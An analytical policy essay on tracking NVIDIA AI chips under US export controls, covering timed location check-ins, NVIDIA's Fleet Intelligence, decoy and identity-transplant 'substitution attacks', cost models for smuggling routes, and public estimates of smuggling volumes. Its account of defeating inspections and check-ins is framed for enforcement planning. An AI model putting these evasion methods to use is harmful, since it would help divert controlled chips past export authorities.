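# When substitution attacks become the cheapest route around AI chip tracking

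## How AI chips are tracked, and the ways around it

AI chip tracking means following advanced processors after their sale to find out whether they are still with the buyer, and in the country, that an export authority approved. Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models, and most come from the American company NVIDIA. A tracking regime is the set of rules, records, inspections and electronic checks that an authority or chipmaker uses to follow the chips. As of December 2026, the electronic checks are still largely voluntary, though Congress and NVIDIA are both moving to make them less so.

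Tracking exists because of US export controls. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to send the most capable AI chips to China. The most advanced chip currently allowed there is the H200, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Maggie Eastland reported in early December 2026 that the Trump administration has allowed H200 sales to Chinese customers case by case, and that NVIDIA has recently stopped making them. The newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips may not be sold there. Chinese AI developers want them because training a leading model takes a large cluster of fast chips, and a cluster of weaker ones needs more chips, electricity and engineering to do the same work.

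A chip that left the United States lawfully can still end up in China through diversion, in which its first buyer sends it on. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found restricted processors moving through research initiatives, shell companies and shipments routed via Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. An authority trying to stop diversion has a limited budget and must guess which route evaders will take next.

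### Paperwork, inspection and check-in

Before a sale, the exporter checks the buyer's name against government lists of restricted parties, asks what the chips are for and, where the rules require it, applies for a licence. This process is cheap and effective against a buyer whose name is on a list. It works much less well against a front company, which buys chips in its own name for a hidden buyer, because everything in the paperwork may be accurate except who will end up with the chips. The paperwork also doesn't record what happens to the chips after the sale.

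Officials of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, or the chipmaker's own staff then inspect the site in person and compare the racks with the records. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under US and Singaporean investigation for suspected diversion, by saying that NVIDIA had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A count shows how many devices were in the building that day, but to confirm that they are the same devices that left the factory, the inspector has to read an identifier for each one, usually a serial number, and trust it.

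An electronic check-in is a message in which a chip, or software running alongside it, reports the chip's identity and gives the recipient a way to estimate its location. Nobody has to travel, so the check can happen every day instead of once a year. The recipient needs to compare the reports with a registry that lists each chip, its buyer and where it is meant to be used.

### A timed check-in, step by step

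GPS is a poor way to locate AI chips because its signals are weak inside data centres and easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, compares the options and favours measuring how long a message takes to travel.

To check a chip that the registry lists in Seoul, the verifier uses a server at a known address in the same city. The server sends the chip an unpredictable random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and returns the signature. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the entry on file for that chip. Because each challenge is new, nobody can pass the check by replaying an old reply.

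The delay then gives a limit on distance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the device that replied is at most

D = 200 × T

kilometres away. The server measures the round trip, so T is half of what the clock shows. A round trip of 4 milliseconds gives a T of 2 and a D of 400 kilometres. The Chinese port of Qingdao is about 600 kilometres from Seoul, by IAPS's figure, so the reply did not come from there. Any round trip under 6 milliseconds would rule Qingdao out. The time the chip spends computing its signature adds to the measured delay, which makes the limit looser but never wrong.

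A slow reply, however, proves very little, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times farther from Seoul. For 356 milliseconds, the formula gives a D of 35,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a reply that slow doesn't rule out any location. The verifier therefore needs servers close to the chips it wants to clear, most densely in the countries around China.

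A tracking regime also has to choose what signal speed to assume. Someone with a radio or satellite link might beat the speed of fibre, so the safe assumption is the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, which nobody can beat. But after what it calls a moderate amount of experimentation, IAPS expected that, under this assumption, perhaps more than half of the checks on chips that really were nearby would fail to clear them. That many failures would take up investigators' time on honest customers.

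With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each and locate the chip where the circles overlap. Precision ranges from about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method and how many servers are nearby. A coarse location is enough for export control, which mostly requires showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country. IAPS thought a software-only version for this purpose was feasible in the near future and would probably cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

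In the Seoul example, the calculation shows that a device holding the secret key was within 400 kilometres of the server at that moment. It locates the chip only if the key is inside that chip and nowhere else. If the key were in another device in Seoul, the signature would be valid and the distance correct, but the chip could be in Shenzhen. IAPS states its assumption that the key exists only in the chip, and leaves much of the cryptographic side to later research.

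### Decoys and transplants

An identity binding is whatever ties a recorded identity to one physical chip, and some bindings are much stronger than others. A printed label is only glued to the casing. A serial number reported by software is only as reliable as the software and the people who run the machine. A secret key in the hardware is harder to move because the chip is designed to keep it in. A measured physical trait, such as tiny manufacturing differences between chips, should be stronger still, since an evader would have to imitate it.

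A substitution attack exploits a weak binding: it makes something else pass for a tracked chip that its holder has moved or sold on. One form is the decoy, a fake, dead or lesser device that the holder shows or connects in place of the missing chip. Imagine a data centre in Southeast Asia that has declared 500 servers, sends 200 of them to China and fills the gaps with 200 broken machines in similar cases. An inspector who counts will find 500. (US prosecutors have alleged the use of dummy servers in a case involving equipment from the American manufacturer Super Micro.)

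The other form is the transplant, which moves or copies the chip's identity to another device so that the original can leave unnoticed. Suppose the same data centre sells a new GPU and keeps an old one, which now reports the new one's serial number. The check-ins continue from the right city with the right serial number. A decoy with no identity of its own passes a count but fails an identity check, whereas a transplant passes both if the identity is bound to the chip weakly enough to be moved or copied.

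An evader who does not mind being discovered needs neither of them and can unplug the chip and ship it. It then becomes a silent chip, one that has stopped checking in. IAPS lists silent chips among the things regulators would want to investigate, but chips also break and data centres lose connections, so silence alone is weak evidence of diversion. The same paper borrows a distinction between covert adversaries, such as shell companies, which will spend substantial sums but want to avoid getting caught, and open ones, such as rogue states, which do not care if they are caught. Substitution is mostly useful to covert adversaries, since a front company that plans to buy again next quarter has a reason to keep its chips reporting.

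### Other ways to the same computing power

Even an evader who wants to stay undetected has alternatives. Plain smuggling means moving the chips across the border, using front companies and false papers where necessary, without trying afterwards to make it look as if they never left. Legacy chips were sold before tracking applied or cannot support the checks, so a buyer can move them without missing a check-in. Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, usually by renting them. The hardware stays where the registry lists it, but a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 has begun to restrict this access. Non-US accelerators, such as the Ascend chips of the Chinese company Huawei, do the same kind of work and fall outside NVIDIA's tracking.

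### The position in December 2026

No US law yet requires chipmakers to build tracking into the AI chips they export or attach it to them, but the Chip Security Act would. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the final version of the annual defence bill after Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman and the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December. Negotiators had not yet released the text and Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it was past the stage when the White House typically lobbies for final changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one will probably pass too.

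According to Eastland, the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking *or* inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, one that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. In that version, the mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination qualify. Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little in the negotiations. If that wording survives, the Commerce Department could meet the Act's requirement by having inspectors check chips against a list, which is the check that decoys are best suited to defeat. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, adds that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an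 operator who expects a visit can move the evidence out first.

The committee's text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to implement it, and refers the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A bill signed in December 2026 would take effect by December 2027, probably with tools that already exist.

The most prominent of those tools is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power, to use the software. NVIDIA says that customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Enrolment had previously been voluntary, except that Southeast Asian providers reportedly had to join to get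 official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. The announcement gives no start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalty for neoclouds that fail to comply.

Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance product and still looks like one. NVIDIA describes it in a technical post of May 2026. Customers install a small program, called the agent, on the computers that house the GPUs. The agent reads data on usage, temperature, power, errors and software versions and streams it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, and customers view the results on a dashboard. The agent's code is open, so customers can see what it collects.

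The software establishes a chip's identity more firmly on newer generations. According to the same post, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs sign measurements of their own state using a certificate on the device. An NVIDIA service compares these measurements with the expected values, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence also runs on Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, but without this signed check, so the inventory of those chips relies on what the customer's machine reports.

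NVIDIA has not set out how it will verify location, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) observed. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* has customers create "Compute Zones", such as a data centre or a country, and assign each machine to one by hand, so the zone is the customer's own claim. The May post describes no timed check, but NVIDIA has built one. TechInformed, relaying Reuters, described a then unreleased feature that estimates a chip's country from the time it takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. It is unclear which method an audit would rely on. Only the timed check would constrain a dishonest customer, because it limits how far the chip can be from the servers.

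The customer can download an inventory report signed by NVIDIA and pass it to an auditor. NVIDIA's *Reports* explains that the signature proves the Fleet Intelligence service produced the file and nobody has altered it since. The signature cannot prove that the customer's machines sent accurate data to the service. Tom's Hardware says that NVIDIA itself does not automatically receive location data from everyone who uses the software.

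Fleet Intelligence cannot switch a chip off. When NVIDIA presented the software in December 2025, it said that the software cannot modify a GPU's configuration or operation and that NVIDIA GPUs contain no kill switches. IAPS had discussed "region locking", which would stop or slow a chip if nobody could verify its location, but NVIDIA's software does not do this. A GPU that stops reporting after leaving its data centre still runs at full speed, and the evader faces consequences only if an investigator follows up on the missing reports or a supplier refuses the next order.

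## How to compare one evasion route with another

The most useful way to compare evasion routes is by the expected cost of an H100-equivalent-year of usable computing power, meaning the work that one NVIDIA H100 chip can do in a year of full use. The routes need a common unit because a buyer of smuggled chips pays most of the cost upfront, a renter pays by the hour, and a buyer of weaker Chinese chips needs more of them for the same work.

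This cost also shows whether a tracking regime is achieving anything. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that a check evaders can beat is still useful if it makes evasion more costly.

### The cost formula

For a single chip, the cost per H100-equivalent-year is

C = (A + R × L + p × K) / (E × U × L)

A is what the evader pays to get the chip installed and working, including middlemen, transport and bribes. R is the yearly running cost, such as electricity and hosting, and L is the number of years of use left in the chip. p is the chance that the evader gets caught, and K is what the evader loses if that happens. In the denominator, E is the chip's capacity in H100-equivalents and U is the share of time it does useful work.

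In an invented example, a chip with twice the capacity of an H100 costs $60,000 to acquire and $5,000 a year to run, lasts four years and does useful work 75% of the time. The evader also has a 10% chance of losing $100,000. The expected total cost is $60,000 + $20,000 + $10,000 = $90,000, and the chip delivers 2 × 0.75 × 4 = 6 H100-equivalent-years, so C is $15,000. If a lawful buyer pays $12,000 per H100-equivalent-year, the evasion premium (what a route costs above the lawful market price) is $3,000, or 25%. For rented chips, A is close to zero, R is the rent and L is the length of the contract.

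The value of A depends heavily on who does the smuggling. Grunewald and Aird (2023) assumed in *AI chip smuggling into China* that smugglers charge only enough to break even, but noted that independent smugglers could charge far more. An independent smuggler's price already includes compensation for the smuggler's own risk, so for someone who buys from one, p × K should cover only what the buyer stands to lose. Otherwise, the formula counts the smuggler's risk twice.

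The term p × K comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. When we multiply the chance by the loss, we also assume that evaders are risk-neutral, so that a 10% chance of losing $100,000 bothers them as much as a certain loss of $10,000.

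Real offenders may respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty, although the formula gives both the same weight. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the size of the punishment did. In his theory, this means the offenders liked risk. If chip smugglers resemble them, raising the chance of being caught by a tenth will deter them more than raising the penalty by a tenth.

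### Quantity limits and the order in which routes fill

A comparison of routes should include how many chips each can supply as well as the cost per chip, because a cheap route that supplies only 1,000 chips is of little use to someone who needs 20,000. Grunewald and Aird estimated both for two ways of smuggling NVIDIA chips in 2025. Many shell companies, each buying small lots from distributors, could move about 1,500 chips a year at a premium of about 25%. That limit came from the number of distributors, how many shell companies could buy from each without standing out, and how much each company could order. A few front companies buying in bulk could move about 14,000 at a premium of roughly 3%, but they would first have to set up real, if minimal, cloud businesses.

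These limits are very uncertain. The range for the cloud companies alone was 900 to 210,000 chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, modelled the same two pathways using reported cases. It put the total for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An official should therefore test any conclusion against limits several times higher and lower than the best guess.

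Evaders who need more than the cheapest route can supply will use up that route and then turn to the next cheapest. The table uses invented figures to show this for an evader who needs 20,000 H100-equivalents for a year.

| Route | Cost per H100-equivalent-year | Most it can supply | Amount the evader takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad | $10,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Smuggling, letting chips go silent | $13,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
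| Smuggling with decoys | $16,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Non-US accelerators | $20,000 | 30,000 | 0 |

This evader uses decoys even though two other routes are cheaper, because those two together supply only 15,000 chips. An evader who needed 12,000 chips would not buy decoys. The crossing point, the stage of a tracking regime at which substitution becomes the cheapest remaining route, therefore comes earlier for evaders who need more chips.

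The last route the evader needs also determines how much a new restriction costs them. If an authority blocked renting in this example, the evader would replace the 8,000 rented units with 5,000 more from smuggling with decoys and 3,000 from non-US accelerators, and would pay an extra $60 million. Making decoys impossible would add only $20 million, because non-US accelerators are not much more expensive than smuggling with decoys.

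Adding up routes like this works only if the evader can use the chips separately. Scattered chips can serve many small customers, but training a large model usually takes one big cluster. For training, then, a route is limited by the largest cluster it can supply in one place.

### Do evaders really switch?

The filling order assumes that people who lose one route move to the next, a shift criminologists call displacement. Becker allowed for this in a footnote, noting that how often someone commits one offence depends partly on the risks and penalties for other offences.

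Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, measured displacement from one method of avoiding Philippine import duties to another. The government required inspections of imports from nine Asian countries before shipment but exempted shipments declared at less than $5,000, so importers split large shipments into small ones. In 1990 it lowered the threshold to $500. Yang compared imports from these countries with imports from the rest of the world, which did not need the inspections. Shipments valued between $500 and $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points as a share of imports, while shipments through duty-exempt export processing zones rose by 2.7 points. Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same. Including the cost of the extra inspections, the change left the government about $37 million worse off.

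Yang explains the switch by dividing the cost of a smuggling method into a fixed part, such as setting up a front company, and a part that grows with the amount smuggled. A method with a high fixed cost is worthwhile only for importers with enough duty at stake, and tougher enforcement against the easier method lowers that threshold. As this explanation predicts, displacement was greater for goods with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. Transplants may fit this pattern, since someone has to work out how to move a chip's identity only once and can then repeat it at a lower cost per chip.

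Displacement is less common for ordinary crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* describes a review of 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects. Researchers had looked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of cases. In 27% they found the opposite, with benefits spreading to crimes or places the project had not targeted. In *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke (1987) relate the difference to each crime's opportunities, drawbacks and benefits.

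The Philippine importers are probably the better guide to chip smugglers. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals and people motivated by money are more likely to switch, especially if they have alternatives nearby, and chip smugglers have several. But offenders prefer methods they know and need time to learn new ones, so a smuggler who loses one freight route will probably try another before attempting a transplant. Ranking routes by cost is therefore better for predicting which one evaders will eventually use than how soon they will switch to it.

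### Substitution comes on top of smuggling

A decoy in a Malaysian data centre doesn't give anyone in China computing power, so the real chip still has to cross the border, with the same costs and risks as any other smuggled chip. The decoy is an extra expense. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the conspirators had already shipped the real servers to China when they showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers.

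Substitution is therefore worthwhile only if two conditions hold:

1. Hiding the chip's absence costs less than letting the chip go silent.
2. Smuggling plus hiding costs less than any other route that can still supply enough.

If chips are cheap and easy to rent, nobody needs to smuggle them, however well decoys would work. If nobody investigates chips that stop reporting, smuggling may be common, but smugglers have no reason to pay for decoys. So an inspector who finds no decoys can't conclude that the inspections are good at catching them.

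### What a decoy is worth

The first condition limits what an evader would pay for a decoy. Suppose a front company diverts N chips per quarter, and its owners lose F if an authority exposes it. F includes the cost of replacing the company, the chips they have paid for but not yet moved, any fines they cannot escape, and all other losses from exposure. If the chance of exposure each quarter is h, the expected quarterly loss is h × F, or h × F / N per diverted chip. This is the p × K of the cost formula, applied to a front company that keeps operating.

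Write h_silent for the chance of exposure if the missing chips go silent and h_decoy for the chance if decoys stand in for them. A decoy that costs d, including its upkeep, pays for itself if

d + h_decoy × F / N < h_silent × F / N

The most it can be worth per chip is therefore

d_max = F × (h_silent − h_decoy) / N

If F were $10 million, the two chances 20% and 5%, and N 500 chips, the ceiling would be $3,000 per chip.

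An authority can strongly influence h_silent. Avellar and Grunewald stress that checks only detect violations, which someone must then investigate. Without that follow-up, h_silent is hardly higher than h_decoy, so a decoy is worth almost nothing to a smuggler. Investigating silent chips makes plain smuggling riskier and gives smugglers a reason to buy decoys.

F varies with the type of front company. Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to replace shell companies easily, but to lose part of a larger investment if a cloud company were exposed. They also assumed that a shell company buys about 100 chips a year, while a cloud company would buy thousands. The cloud company would therefore not necessarily pay more for each decoy, because the ceiling stays the same if F and N are both ten times larger.

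In theory, fines can greatly increase F. CNAS calculated that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of over $200 million. But a penalty deters only those who can be made to pay it, and many front companies operate where US courts have little power.

The formula rests on some assumptions that may fail:

- **The risk is the same every quarter.** With a constant h, a front company lasts 1/h quarters on average, or five quarters at 20%. In practice the evidence builds up. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, describe an alleged smuggling scheme that ran from October 2022 to July 2025, about eleven quarters, and note that investigators reconstructed such cases from shipping and payment records months or years later. Decoys build up too. If 10 of a site's 500 servers are dead replicas, an inspector who tests ten at random has an 18% chance of finding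 one, but with 200 replicas the chance is over 99%.
- **Evaders do not learn.** Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, ran a randomised trial of audits on vendors selling illegal fish in Chile. Audits on a predictable schedule, or very frequent ones, worked less well because the vendors learned how to get around them. Predictable inspections of data centres could lower h_decoy in the same way and make decoys worth more.
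- **The owners can replace the front company at once.** If a replacement takes T quarters to set up, they also lose the profit they would have made in that time. If W is the quarterly profit from smuggling without decoys, after the expected losses from exposure, F in the formula becomes F + W × T. Slower replacement therefore raises the ceiling.
- **Exposure costs the same with or without decoys.** Showing fake servers to an inspector could bring further charges, which would lower the ceiling.

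Estimates of h from court cases also leave out undiscovered schemes. Kim and Tajima (2022) argue in *Smuggling and Border Enforcement* that enforcement sorts smugglers by skill and that the more skilled find other ways across the border. If so, the smugglers still operating are better at avoiding detection than those in the court records. Kim and Tajima also argue that if smugglers collude with officials at border crossings, enforcement elsewhere on the border diverts smuggling without reducing its volume. Similarly, an inspector who takes bribes can bring h_decoy close to zero.

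### Profit-seeking and state-backed evaders

A smuggler working for profit stops when the costs exceed what buyers in China will pay. Costs could rise a lot before that happens. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS's yearly budget for export enforcement is about $55 million. If displacement grows with the money at stake, as it did in the Philippines, these smugglers can afford to switch routes or pay for decoys when enforcement tightens.

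A state-backed evader wants the computing power itself and may accept a price too high for any private smuggler to make a profit. Price still matters, because a 25% premium means a fixed budget buys 20% less computing power. But each route's quantity limits and the time it takes are likely to constrain this evader more than price does.

State backing can raise or lower the value of a decoy. If the state does not mind being discovered, F is small and so is the value of a decoy. But a state that wants to keep its programme secret may have more to lose than any single smuggler. Grunewald and Aird expected BIS to consider restricting chip exports to a whole country if it found several front companies there breaking the rules. A private smuggler would then lose only its own company, while a state running ten companies in that country would lose all ten. An official who estimates F from private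 smugglers could therefore greatly underestimate what a secret state programme would pay for a decoy.

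## What plain smuggling costs and how often it is caught

Substitution costs at least as much as plain smuggling. Public evidence gives a rough idea of how many chips smugglers move and what their customers pay. There is much less evidence on how often investigators catch the smugglers.

### How many chips get through

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, is the largest recent attempt to count smuggled chips. It estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate covers only hardware that entered China, not chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

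Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at each of these two points. To estimate how many chips left the supply chain, it listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may not have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling.

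For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors (journalists had found between 70 and 100), each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adjusted for chips that never pass through a vendor, because journalists are less likely to hear about them.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input and records the spread of results. The diversion estimate had a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the resale estimate had a median of about 700,000. The final estimate averages the two, with more weight on diversion.

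Averaging also narrowed the range. The diversion side alone runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million and the resale side from 230,000 to 2.3 million, so the combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than the lower limit of either side. The narrower range would be reasonable if the errors on the two sides were unrelated, but both rely partly on the same press reports. For planning, 180,000 to 2.3 million is a safer range.

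Two cases, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), make up almost 90% of the alleged total. US prosecutors have brought charges in the Super Micro case but not the Megaspeed case. Epoch AI therefore assumed that 50–100% of the Super Micro servers and 0–100% of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips reached China.

The detection rate, meaning the share of smuggling that has been discovered, has the biggest effect on the diversion estimate. Epoch AI assumed a median of about 25%, and gives the range as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. Suppose 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, which is roughly what Epoch AI's medians imply. The true total would then be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%.

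Nobody has measured what share of smuggled chips is detected. Epoch AI's diversion estimate assumes a detection rate, guided by estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), so officials can't use it to work out the actual rate. The resale estimate allows a rough check because it doesn't depend on the detection rate. If 700,000 H100-equivalents reached China and 130,000 of them have been detected, the rate is about 19%. The two ends of the resale range give 6% and 57%.

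CNAS's median estimate of about 140,000 chips looks far lower than Epoch AI's, mostly because it covers only 2024 and counts chips without adjusting for their computing power. For 2024, Epoch AI's comparison lists 136,000 chips for CNAS and 169,000 for its own model, which is close for estimates this uncertain. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, 103,000 versus 159,000, because Epoch AI assumed that fewer of the chips were A100s, the generation before the H100. Epoch AI added 480,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, when it thinks smuggling grew and about half the chips were Blackwells.

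Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about vendors from CNAS, so their agreement on 2024 is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

### What buyers pay

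Smuggled chips sell in China for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. In three large orders that Epoch lists, buyers paid $120 million for 2,400 H100s, $103 million for about 2,000 and $230 million for 4,800, or around $50,000 per chip including its share of the server. The manufacturer's price was about $50 million for the second order and $180 million for the third, so the premiums were roughly 106% and 28%.

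Grunewald and Aird's premiums of 3% to 25% are much lower because they assumed that smugglers only break even. If an H100 costs $25,000 from the manufacturer and sells for $50,000 in China, smuggling costs at the top of that range would be $6,250, leaving a profit of almost $19,000 for the smuggler and any middlemen. A decoy that cost $1,000 or $2,000 would hardly reduce that profit.

Smuggling raises the price of computing power by less than it raises the price of the chip, because the electricity bill stays the same. If an H100 costs $5,000 a year to run, lasts four years and does useful work 75% of the time, a lawful buyer pays $15,000 per H100-equivalent-year and the buyer of a smuggled one pays about $23,300, or 56% more. The buyer's legal risk adds little, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI.

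Prices for 2026 are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026) identified at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each. The chips came bundled in much larger contracts and may have been different models, so this average is a poor guide to the price of an H100, H200 or B200 server.

For Blackwell chips, we at least have a lawful price for comparison. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the Chinese company ByteDance planned to use about 500 systems in Malaysia, containing about 36,000 B200s and costing over $2.5 billion. That is roughly $5 million per system, or $70,000 per chip.

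In November 2026, Bloomberg found that a company in Shanghai had pledged a rack of GB300s, a newer Blackwell product, as collateral for a $14 million loan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026). The loan is nearly three times the cost of one of ByteDance's systems. But it doesn't establish the rack's price, because the lender may have relied on other security too. It is also unclear whether the US had authorised the rack's export.

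Policy changes have probably both raised and lowered grey-market prices. Between April and July 2025, the US blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China in those months. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US lifted the block, although China then restricted H20 imports.

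President Trump formally approved limited H200 exports in January 2026, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). A lawful supply of H200s should lower the price of smuggled H100s and H200s more than that of smuggled Blackwells, which China cannot buy lawfully. Freedom Bunker reported that in late November 2026 NVIDIA told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. That leaves fewer chips to divert from those countries, so the price of smuggled chips should rise unless falling GPU rental prices in Asia lead buyers to rent instead.

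### Charges, seizures and long delays

By November 2026, US authorities had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments reported in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The Commerce Department claimed that monetary penalties had risen 18-fold since the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export-control cases, not just chips.

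Seizures have been small compared with the trade. In Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas-based investigation, US authorities seized more than $50 million of GPUs, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). In the Super Micro case, the Justice Department accuses three people of conspiring to sell billions of dollars of servers to buyers in China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly traces $510 million of these servers to China in April and May 2025 alone, about ten times the value of the Gatekeeper seizure.

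It usually takes more than two years for a case to reach the public:

- **Operation Gatekeeper.** Prosecutors date the scheme from at least November 2023. Police arrested two men in late November and early December 2025, about 24 months later, as California Insider's *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips* reports.
- **The Florida case.** The Justice Department alleges that four people conspired to export GPUs to China from September 2023. The first arrests came in November 2025, 26 months later.
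- **The Thai orders.** The Justice Department alleges that three people used the names of Thai companies to buy servers for China, and that one of them ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023. Prosecutors announced the charges 29 months later, in March 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026).
- **The Singapore purchases.** Two companies bought 917 servers between May 2024 and February 2025. In November 2026, 30 months after the first purchase, Singapore charged a director of one of them, who was also the other's chief operating officer. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* says that prosecutors allege the companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to crimes by the seller.

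These are allegations, and investigators may have known about the schemes long before they brought charges. Even so, a front company that diverts 500 chips a quarter for 29 months will divert nearly 5,000 before its owners appear in court.

Smugglers whom the police can reach risk severe punishment. A Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million of NVIDIA chips faces up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Sentencing takes time, and one Gatekeeper defendant was still on bond awaiting his sentence when the Justice Department updated its account in January 2026. CNAS observes that past smuggling of American technology to China has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties.

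### Why a front company makes silence cheap

Epoch AI's detection rate is not the same as h, the chance each quarter that an authority exposes a front company. But it gives an idea of how large h might be. If a scheme runs for n quarters with the same h in each, the chance q that it comes to light is

q = 1 − (1 − h)^n

The schemes in these cases typically ran for around two years, so n = 8 quarters. If the detection rate over the whole scheme (q) is 25%, the rate per quarter (h) is about 3.5%. With q at 10%, h is 1.3%, and with q at 80%, it is 18%. These values of h are probably too high for a front company, because some schemes are discovered only after they have ended, when the company has little left to lose. The calculation also treats the detection rate as a share of schemes, whereas Epoch AI estimated it as a share of computing power.

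The loss from exposure, F, can also be very small. In the Thai case, the alleged conspirators needed little more than a company name to put on the order. In the Super Micro case, the indictment alleges that the company buying the servers could not store or use so many. A company like this has no data centre for the authorities to seize, and its owners can abandon it and register another.

Suppose a shell company costs $50,000 to replace and diverts 25 chips a quarter. If h is 3.5%, the expected loss from exposure is 0.035 × $50,000 / 25 = $70 per chip. For a larger front company that would lose $10 million and diverts 500 chips a quarter, the expected loss is $700 per chip. A decoy that removed all risk of exposure would be worth no more than these amounts, so most smugglers would have had little reason to buy decoys under the enforcement of 2024 and 2025.

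This leaves out prison, which may be what organisers living in the United States fear most. It also leaves out the supplier's goodwill, which can be worth far more than the front company. The fake servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme make sense because billions of dollars of future shipments depended on the manufacturer continuing to supply the same buyer.

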